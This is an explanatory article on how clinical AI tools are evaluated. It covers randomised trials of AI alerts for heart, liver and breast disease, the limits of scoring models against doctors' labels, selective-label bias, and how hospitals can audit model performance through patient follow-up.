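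Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined the two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They estimate that the alerts raise new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case per 204 patients screened. They rate the certainty of this estimate as high in the text but low in the summary table. One reason given in the table is that the clinicians knew who had an alert, which is unavoidable when the alert works by informing them. The other, more serious reason is that the three trials used different follow-up periods and the Nigerian one combined the ECG with a digital stethoscope.

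The second new trial, DULCE, used the ECG to look for liver disease. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises its results for 15,596 patients of 98 primary care teams in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Alerts recommended a series of non-invasive tests for fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Within 180 days, doctors diagnosed advanced chronic liver disease in 1.0% of patients in the alert group and 0.5% under usual care. About 85% of the newly diagnosed patients had no symptoms. Simonetto, Rushlow and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* to the trial's paper in March, a month after that summary appeared, so some details may have changed.

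DULCE's model flagged about 17% of patients, nearly three times EAGLE's share. Only 4.4% of flagged patients in the alert group received the diagnosis, or about one in 23, compared with one in five in EAGLE. Boateng and Duong note that clinicians did not always follow the alerts, so some cases among the flagged patients probably went undiagnosed. The follow-up tests are also less conclusive than a biopsy and can put patients near a cut-off in the wrong category.

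### MRI scans for women with a high AI score

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Stockholm trial in which women were selected for testing without a doctor's decision. The trial offered a place to women whose mammogram radiologists had judged normal but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. The score combines three estimates: the woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and how far the image shows signs of cancer. Women who accepted had an even chance of being offered an MRI scan.

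Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer, or 64 per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 47 to 88), about one in 16. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, chose women by the usual criterion, extremely dense breast tissue, and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, or one in 61. Selection by AI therefore appears to find nearly four times as many cancers per scan.

However, the two figures come from different trials in different countries, and ScreenTrustMRI had no group chosen by density. Volunteers may also have had a higher risk than other flagged women. The two methods do choose different people. Only 12% of the Stockholm women with extremely dense breasts had a score high enough for the trial, and three quarters of the women with high scores were in the next density category down.

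The result is also much better than the 8 cancers per 1,000 flagged mammograms that the arbiters in Aberdeen found by looking at the same images again. Some of the difference arises because the Aberdeen model had a looser cut-off and flagged a larger share of women. In hindsight, some of the Stockholm mammograms showed subtle signs of cancer. Salim and colleagues planned to have radiologists re-read them all, which would show how many of the cancers a panel could have found without the scan.

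No doctor was involved in the decision, so it was left to the women, and only 34% of those invited joined the trial. Of those assigned to MRI, 84% had the scan. Salim and colleagues estimate that the 36 cancers equal 63% of those that would otherwise have appeared before or at the next screening in a population of 8,101 women. This estimate assumes that every woman with a high score has an MRI. If uptake were the same as in the trial, the share would be about 18%, though more women might accept if the invitation guaranteed a scan.

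Results for tested patients can therefore make a programme look more effective than it is. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which a model selected patients to be tested for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Among the high-risk patients who were tested, 9.41% were diagnosed with this or a related condition, compared with 4.93% under usual care. Among all high-risk patients in the group offered tests, 5.63% were diagnosed, which was not significantly different from usual care.

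### When the test needs a reader

The two radiologists who read the Stockholm MRI scans knew that every woman had a high AI score. They classified 464 scans as normal or benign, and those women had no further tests. Only later follow-up could reveal any cancer the radiologists missed on those scans.

The radiologists also underestimated some of the spots they reported. Of the 54 spots they classed as "probably benign" on these MRI scans, 7 (13%) turned out to be cancer, whereas the rate for mammogram findings in that class should be below 2%. The hospital found those seven cancers because Swedish doctors usually biopsy such spots. At a hospital that preferred to wait and scan again, seven of the 36 diagnoses might have come months later. The biopsy came only after a series of human readings, and 24 women with a reported spot had not had one when Salim and colleagues published their results.

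Echocardiograms need trained staff too, and a small difference in measurement can move a patient's ejection fraction from 51% to 49%, across the cut-off for diagnosis. This probably doesn't explain the increase in diagnoses in the Taiwanese trial, which came mainly from patients with an ejection fraction between 31% and 40%, well below the cut-off. The number of mild cases did not rise significantly.

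### Alerts that changed nothing further on

Two large British trials published in 2026 found no benefit, and in both the model had little effect on who was tested. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave 96 primary care practices AI stethoscopes that check for heart failure and two other heart conditions, and compared these practices with 109 that did not receive them. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in the practices with AI stethoscopes (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

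The clinicians hardly used the devices, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with about 702,000 registered patients, or one for every 55 patients. Detection was higher where clinicians used the device, but they may have used it mostly on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

The other trial, LungIMPACT, used a model to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, from UHB, a Birmingham hospital trust. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly, and the median was 44 days with the model. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026).

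*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting. Its result provides little evidence about alerts that lead directly to a test, because a flag in LungIMPACT brought forward a radiologist's opinion by 13 hours but did not change the rest of the pathway. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* notes that NHS patients with a suspicious X-ray are supposed to have a CT within 72 hours. A trial in which the flag directly triggered a CT booking would be much closer to ScreenTrustMRI.

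### Whether finding more disease helps patients

If an alert leads doctors to test more people at high risk, they will almost certainly find more disease, but those people may not live longer or better. Treatment may not help them, some would never have become ill from what the test found (overdiagnosis), and follow-on procedures can do harm. Mayo Clinic, which ran DULCE, published a statement that the technology "may have saved lives", but the trial measured diagnoses and tests, not deaths or liver failure.

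Tsai and colleagues did count deaths and found no difference. Within 30 days, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the usual-care group had died. The trial was very unlikely to detect a difference because only about 0.4% of patients gained a diagnosis. Even if early treatment had saved every one of them, the difference in deaths would have been too small to distinguish from chance. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show a benefit to patients, and calls for trials that measure hospital admissions, quality of life and survival. HEART-AI, one of the trials that *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists as under way or planned, will also mainly measure detection and the time to an echocardiogram.

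The evidence is more advanced for breast MRI. In DENSE, women invited for a scan had half as many interval cancers as women who were not invited, which suggests that the scans found tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. The main outcome in ScreenTrustMRI is similar. It is the number of women who, within 27 months of screening, have an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Follow-up was due to end in August 2025, but Salim and colleagues do not appear to have published the result yet.

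## Studies that judge models by outcomes instead of doctors' opinions

Trials that count diagnoses and deaths are slow and expensive, so developers often score a model by how often it agrees with doctors. This score can't show that the model is more accurate than the doctors, because the model's correct answers count as errors whenever the doctors are wrong.

Suppose a radiologist and a model each classify ten lung nodules. All ten patients then have a biopsy, which for simplicity is always right.

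| Nodule | Radiologist | Model | Biopsy | Model scored against the radiologist | Model scored against the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Right | Right |
| 2 | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Right | Right |
| 3 | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Right | Right |
| 4 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Right | Right |
| 5 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Right | Right |
| 6 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Right | Right |
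| 7 | Harmless | Cancer | Cancer | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | Cancer | Harmless | Harmless | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Harmless | Harmless | Cancer | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | Cancer | Harmless | Cancer | Wrong | Wrong |

According to the biopsies, the model is right about eight of the ten nodules and the radiologist about seven. If the radiologist's answers are used as the key instead, the model scores only seven. It loses points on nodules 7 and 8, where it is right and she is wrong, and gains one on nodule 9, where they make the same mistake. A model that made no mistakes would also score seven, while one that copied her answers would score ten.

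A panel's consensus is usually a better reference standard than one radiologist's opinion, but a model scored against either can't score higher than the standard itself. It can agree with the panel more often than a single radiologist does, but that doesn't establish that it is more accurate than the panel. A model may be more accurate than the doctors who labelled its training cases, because training can average out their random errors, but this can't be detected by comparing the model with their labels. *Conceptual, Regulatory and Strategic Imperatives in the Early Days of EEG-Based Biomarker* makes a similar point about new biological markers. Researchers often hope a marker will prove better than the subjective rating it is checked against, but a single validation study can't logically demonstrate that.

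Laboratory tests can have this problem too. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* describes reviews of hepatitis tests in which newer tests often looked worse than the standard one. In many cases, there was no clear reference for checking the standard test's accuracy.

Researchers still use panels to score language models. *From risk classification to clinical action*, a 2026 study on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, used five senior clinicians, who judged each case separately and then met to settle their disagreements. They set the answers before any model responded, but a mistake all five shared would still have counted as correct. The physicians who judged o1's diagnoses in Boston at least knew what later happened to each patient.

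### Five AI tools in one radiology department

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied how a large US hospital dealt with this problem. They spent 11 months observing managers in its radiology department, most of whom were also practising radiologists. The managers had picked five AI tools with impressive published results and tested each in a local pilot. The table shows each tool's published accuracy, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference standard, and what the developers and the hospital treated as the correct answer.

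| Tool | Published accuracy | Developers' reference standard | Hospital's reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85–0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79–0.91 | Outlines drawn by experts | Outlines drawn by one expert |
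| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it". When the managers looked for explanations, they found that the readers who labelled cases for the mammogram tool had not looked at each woman's earlier images. The developers wanted a fair comparison with the model, which used only the current image, but a radiologist who ignored earlier images when diagnosing patients would be committing malpractice.

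The managers then began to doubt their own answers. One who was testing the bone-age tool said, "I have no idea how good we are." No outside check on bone age exists, and experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases.

The developers of the two breast tools had used biopsies. Biopsy results and long-term records are expensive and hard to obtain, so the hospital scored both tools mostly against one radiologist. A poor score could therefore mean that the tool was weak or that the radiologist was wrong.

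The hospital remained undecided about both breast tools but went ahead with the other three, although the evidence for their accuracy was no better. Managers thought the existing ways of measuring bone age and brain tumours were so poor that even a flawed tool might help. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so its mistakes seemed less dangerous.

### Training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

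A different reference standard can reveal what experts have been missing. In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or radiologists might be overlooking damage inside it. Their usual scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, comes from decades-old research on white British patients.

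In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and other institutions trained a model on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades. They used 25,049 knee X-rays of 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. For each X-ray, the model predicted how the person had answered a standard questionnaire about pain in that knee. The researchers then tested the model on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 other people.

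| Comparison between Black and other patients | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same model score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The model's only input was the X-ray, so the images must contain information about pain that the grades leave out. It also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it was not just detecting a patient's race. When the researchers trained it without any Black patients, it explained only about half as much of the gap. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would probably have missed the same information that the grades do.

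The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the model was using. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between people, compared with 10% for the grades. Using its score to decide who qualifies for a knee replacement would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. But the study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, which would require measuring a different outcome.

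### When nobody tested the patient

Everyone in the knee study had both an X-ray and a pain score. Ordinary hospital records are less complete, because a hospital usually learns whether a patient has a blocked heart artery only if a doctor orders a test. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they are known only for patients whom someone chose to test or treat. The resulting error in estimates of a test's or model's accuracy is called verification bias.

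Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery. A model flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors test 80% of the patients it flags and 10% of the rest, and every test result is correct. Among the tested patients, 52 have a blocked artery, and the model flagged 48 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 92% instead of 60%. The other 153 tested patients are healthy, and the model flagged 72 of them, so its specificity appears to be 53% instead of 90%.

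Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared a heart-attack model with emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test. For tested patients, they measured how often a test led to treatment for a blocked artery. For untested patients, who had no test results, they looked for later harm that a missed heart attack could have caused, including death. The untested patients whom the model rated high risk went on to suffer serious harm. If doctors had skipped those tests because they had noticed something reassuring that was not in the model's data, these patients should have stayed well.

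Some of those patients might have become ill for other reasons, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency shifts. Doctors on some shifts test more patients than doctors on others, and a patient's shift depends largely on when she arrives. Similar patients therefore have different chances of being tested, almost as in a randomised trial. This comparison also indicated that doctors often tested the wrong patients. A panel reviewing the same records might have approved the doctors' decisions, especially if its members also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

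### How a normal heart trace can look dangerous

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that a model trained only on tested patients can learn the opposite of the truth. The paper studies ECGs and acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. Some of these conditions produce clear changes on an ECG, but another, unstable angina, often doesn't, so doctors diagnose it from symptoms and further tests.

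In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG. They test few patients with a normal ECG, usually because of something missing from the model's data, such as typical chest pain. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 80% of those who are sick but only 4% of those who are healthy.

| ECG | Sick, all patients | Sick, tested patients | Sick, untested patients |
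|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 78 (51%) | 10 of 922 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would predict twice as much risk for patients with a normal ECG as for those with an abnormal one. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the pattern is real among tested patients but doesn't hold for everyone else, including most of the people the hospital would want the model to assess.

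Schubert and colleagues found this reversal in real emergency patients. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models ranked a treated patient above an untreated one 74% to 77% of the time. Among patients who weren't catheterised, they ranked someone who had a major cardiac event within 30 days above someone who didn't 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

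Part of the drop could reflect the change of outcome, since many missed cases never lead to a major event and some events have other causes. But the choice of what to predict mattered a great deal. When Schubert and colleagues trained models only on conditions visible on an ECG, using patients from a Chinese hospital, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina scored 0.31.

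A hospital could make the same mistake if it trained a system only on lung nodules that doctors chose to biopsy. To check for it, the hospital would have to follow the patients who weren't biopsied, or test a small random sample of them where the test is safe enough.

### Deaths, and treatments that change the outcome

Death certificates avoid the problem of selective testing, because nobody has to order a test for a death to be recorded. Obermeyer's team used them to train a model that predicts sudden cardiac death within a year. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their *Nature* paper, they used 441,614 ECGs from a Swedish regional health system. Scientific American reports that the work also revealed a warning sign in the heart's electrical activity. A model trained to copy cardiologists' readings would have been unlikely to learn this sign, because cardiologists weren't using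 it.

Such a model could help doctors decide who needs an implanted defibrillator, a device that stops dangerous heart rhythms. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), submitted to a US House committee, Obermeyer says that doctors implant these devices in many people who never need them and miss others who do. Better predictions alone don't prove that using the model would save more lives.

Death certificates are also imperfect because the cause of death, unlike the date, is often a doctor's judgement, particularly when someone dies suddenly at home.

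Treatment can also change the outcome a model is supposed to predict. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect a patient never to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record then appears to confirm their prediction, but nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered. As its title indicates, the study uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, so the reference standard for these patients is again an opinion.

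A randomised trial can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing whole groups. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) found significantly fewer deaths within 90 days when doctors received warnings about high-risk hospital patients. Such a trial can show that the warnings helped without establishing what was wrong with each patient.

### Whether early cancer has a correct answer

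Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that there is no objective standard for diagnosing early cancer. Pathologists can look at the same tissue and disagree about whether it is cancer, so a model trained on their diagnoses learns to reproduce disputed judgements. Health Imaging quotes them as saying that such a model will be more consistent than people, but its diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

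They also question what the diagnosis means. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, they describe cancer as a tumour "destined to cause symptoms", but a pathologist sees the tissue at only one moment. Some tumours that look like cancer under the microscope would never have caused symptoms, so finding them is overdiagnosis. In *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, Adamson warns that AI could find more of them. In the table of ten nodules, the model gained a point for calling nodule 7 cancer. If that tumour would never have grown, the patient could have had unnecessary surgery.

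Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, following the patient can't show whether it was overdiagnosed, because nobody can see whether it would have caused harm if left alone. Comparing screened and unscreened groups can show how common overdiagnosis is. Suppose, many years after a screening trial, doctors have diagnosed 100 cancers in the screened group and 80 in an unscreened group of the same size. About 20 of the 100 were probably overdiagnosed, but nobody can tell which ones.

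Adamson and Welch's argument therefore counts strongly against treating a biopsy as the final answer, but less strongly against judging models by what happens to patients. According to *Physician viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, they also think the effect on a patient's life is what ultimately matters.

Adamson and Welch also think disagreement between experts is useful. In an opinion piece for the Miami Herald, they write that patients with an early cancer should be more hopeful if pathologists disagreed about the diagnosis than if they all thought it was obvious. They propose training AI to recognise an intermediate category between "cancer" and "not cancer". A hospital could then consider monitoring patients in that category instead of operating at once. It would still need to know how those patients fared to learn whether monitoring them was wise.

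### From measurement to judgement

*Position*, a 2026 paper on machine learning, argues that every "ground truth", meaning the answers researchers treat as correct, is a human construction. But some answers depend on human judgement much more than others, and the table starts with the outcome that depends on it least.

| Reference standard | What it records | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
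| Death from any cause | Whether and when the patient died | Hardly anywhere |
| Laboratory value | The amount of a substance in a sample | Choosing the test and the cut-off for "abnormal" |
| Pathology | Cells in a piece of tissue | Deciding whether their pattern counts as cancer |
| Imaging | Shapes and shadows inside the body | Noticing a finding and deciding what it is |
| Patient's report | How the patient feels or functions | The patient's own rating |

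Someone still has to decide what a laboratory value stands for. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides for a talk, Obermeyer asks which variable a model of heart attacks should predict. Candidates include troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a particular change on the ECG. A model could predict one well and the other badly, and people have to decide which matters more for treatment.

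A reference standard for checking a model must be relevant to the decision and independent of the opinions the model might have copied, so the order of the table is also not a ranking of usefulness. A patient's report depends heavily on judgement, but it is the best evidence of pain, and a radiologist's mistake can't affect it as long as the patient doesn't know the radiologist's reading. Death is the easiest outcome to verify, but it provides no evidence about a bone-age estimate or a sore knee.

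Tests and patient follow-up can settle whether an artery is blocked, whether a nodule has grown, or whether patients who received a treatment lived longer than similar patients who didn't, but not how much a patient should mind an operation or how much risk she should accept to avoid one.

In the earlier worked example, operating was better than leaving the nodule alone once the chance of cancer exceeded 16.7%. For a patient who would mind an unnecessary operation twice as much, that threshold rises to 28.6%. If both patients have a 20% chance of cancer and can have no further tests, surgery is the better choice for the first but not the second. Outcome records can show whether the 20% is accurate, but the doctor has to ask each patient how much she would mind an unnecessary operation.

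## Patient follow-up as a delayed check on clinical AI

An outcome audit compares a model's stored answers with what later happened to the patients. It can cover everyone the model assessed, including the people it cleared, whereas a biopsy or a further scan checks the model on one patient.

### How an outcome audit works

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients with small lung nodules. Patients with a high score go to a specialist clinic, and those with a low score go home with no further scans. The hospital wants to know how many of the patients sent home have cancer.

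Clinical AI software should save every score, with the time and the model's version number, before any clinician acts on it. If a score rises only after a doctor has started treatment, it may reflect the doctor's suspicion rather than predict anything.

The hospital then fixes the outcome and the time window, for example lung cancer confirmed by a pathologist within two years of the scan. A short window misses slow-growing tumours, and a long one includes tumours that formed after the scan. Ruling out cancer can take much longer than finding it. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening*, a study at a Norwegian hospital, treated a high AI score as a false alarm only if the woman stayed free of cancer through two further screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

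Next, the hospital links its scores to a cancer registry. If 20 of 10,000 cleared patients have cancer and six of them receive the diagnosis elsewhere, the hospital's own records will show only 14.

Patient follow-up should also compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and type of scanner, because a good average can hide a failure in one group. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, warns that an undetected decline in performance, even in small subgroups, can put patients at risk.

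The hospital should decide in advance what result will trigger a change, so that nobody can explain away a bad one afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. Crossing the warning threshold might start an investigation, while crossing the stop threshold would suspend the model. The hospital also needs a plan for restoring the previous version if an update makes things worse.

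Patients the AI clears need the most attention, because follow-up tests soon reveal false alarms but nobody looks again at the people sent home. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that 1.8% of the cancers Norwegian radiologists found at screening were in the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores. The radiologists found those cancers because they read every mammogram. If the model alone had cleared that 70%, these cancers would have gone undetected until the women developed symptoms or had their next screening.

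*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers found a median of 239 days after a negative mammogram. The model gave eight of the mammograms a low score and marked the right place in only three. Nine of the 18 cancers were found on MRI scans of women under surveillance for high risk. Similar cancers could still be undiagnosed in women who had no MRI, a problem known as selective labels.

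### How MASAI used the AI score

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, as far as its researchers know. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how a model called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. They were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images unaided. Their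 instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second could see the first's assessment, so the trial did not compare the model with two independent opinions. Radiologists in both groups could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, counted for two years after the last screening. The table combines results from both papers, with interval cancer totals calculated from the published rates.

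| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| – invasive | 75 | 89 |
| – stage T2 or above (larger than about 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
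| – not luminal A, usually the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What two years of follow-up added

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, but the detection results couldn't show how many cancers it missed. Missed cancers were a concern because only one radiologist had read most of the mammograms in the AI group, and a procedure can find more cancers of one kind while missing more of another. The follow-up results showed that a large increase in missed cancers was unlikely.

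The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper confidence limit would have been about 33% higher and the trial would have failed.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI-supported mammography screening was not statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the reduction clinically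 relevant. The smaller numbers of large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared during follow-up, so doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Randomisation should have made the groups alike. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance, but most were probably tumours that double reading would have found at the next screening or later, or that would never have caused harm. If AI-supported screening found many of them early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

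The extra cancers also affect sensitivity, which here is the share of all known cancers that the radiologists found at screening. If only 355 cancers would have surfaced within two years in the AI group, as in the double-reading group, the AI group's sensitivity for those cancers was about 77%, compared with 73.8% for double reading. The increase would then be about three percentage points instead of nearly seven.

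Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three published analyses had breast cancer deaths as an endpoint. The trial also used one model and one type of mammography machine in one country, and it collected no data on ethnicity, so nobody can use it to check for failures in particular ethnic groups. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if the model cleared women on its own.

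### Why a small rise in missed cancers takes years to detect

A programme that already uses a model might want to know whether interval cancers have risen from 1.7 to 2.0 per 1,000. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

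people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With rates of 0.0017 and 0.0020, the formula gives about 322,000 people per group, or 644,000 in all. The table shows how the number changes with the size of the rise and with how common the outcome is.

| Rate before | Rate after | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per 1,000 | 2.0 per 1,000 | 322,000 |
| 1.7 per 1,000 | 2.55 per 1,000 | 46,000 |
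| 1.7 per 1,000 | 3.4 per 1,000 | 13,800 |
| 17 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 31,700 |
| 170 per 1,000 | 200 per 1,000 | 2,600 |

MASAI took about 20 months to recruit its participants. At that pace, recruiting 644,000 women would take about ten years. Two years of follow-up and the six months that MASAI allowed for late registry reports would bring the total to about 12 and a half years. A large national programme could recruit much faster, but it would still have to wait two and a half years after the last screening.

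The model may have changed by then. If the developer released a new version in each year of recruitment, each version would have only about 32,000 women per group. An audit of that size can reliably detect a rise only if the rate reaches about 2.7 per 1,000. The same limit applies to a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the women, so a programme can easily miss a moderate failure there.

Some updates matter less than others. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study from 2023 and 2024, used version 1.7.3 of Transpara, which according to the manufacturer has the same algorithm as the version 1.7.0 used in MASAI. If so, MASAI's results should still apply, but a hospital has only the manufacturer's statement to rely on. General language models change more quickly. OpenAI went from o1 to GPT-5.5 in roughly the time it took just to recruit MASAI's participants.

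A programme can learn sooner if it compares each year's rate of interval cancers with a well-established past rate. Suppose it screens 100,000 women a year and expects 170 interval cancers. It could set a warning threshold at 196, which the count would reach by chance in about one year in 37, and a stop threshold at 210, which it would reach in about one in 600. If the true rate rose from 1.7 to 2.0 per 1,000, the programme would have a 62% chance of a warning from the women screened in the first year. But new scanners, an older population or better registration of cancers could also raise the count, and the programme couldn't rule these out without a comparison group.

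### Accuracy can fall while the labels are still missing

A model's accuracy can deteriorate long before patient outcomes are known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a simulated model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. An alarm was set to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that prove right, fell more than 5% below its starting level. The alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate when the correct answers were available at once, but it never went off during the simulated period when they arrived after months or years, as they would in practice.

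Hospitals often monitor a model's inputs in the meantime, for example by checking whether patients have become older or sicker. In the simulation, the three most influential inputs showed no detectable change while the model got worse. Checks on all 22 inputs raised occasional alerts, including before the model began to deteriorate. Monitoring inputs can reveal a new scanner or a different mix of patients, but if the same inputs start to predict different outcomes, the error can only be detected from outcome data.

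### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Even complete outcome data can mislead if doctors act on the model's warnings. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Once doctors give additional treatment because of a warning, nobody can observe whether the patient would have developed septic shock without it.

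Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would go into septic shock without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags.

| Share of shocks that treatment prevents | Shocks among the 200 flagged | Shocks among the 800 cleared | Apparent sensitivity | Flags that appear correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
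| 90% | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4% |

The model is the same in every row, but it appears to get worse as the treatment gets better. A hospital that judged it by these figures might switch off a system that was preventing 72 of 100 shocks.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found the same effect in simulations. When the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, its sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it was, in relative terms, and the share of its alerts that were correct appeared about 65% lower.

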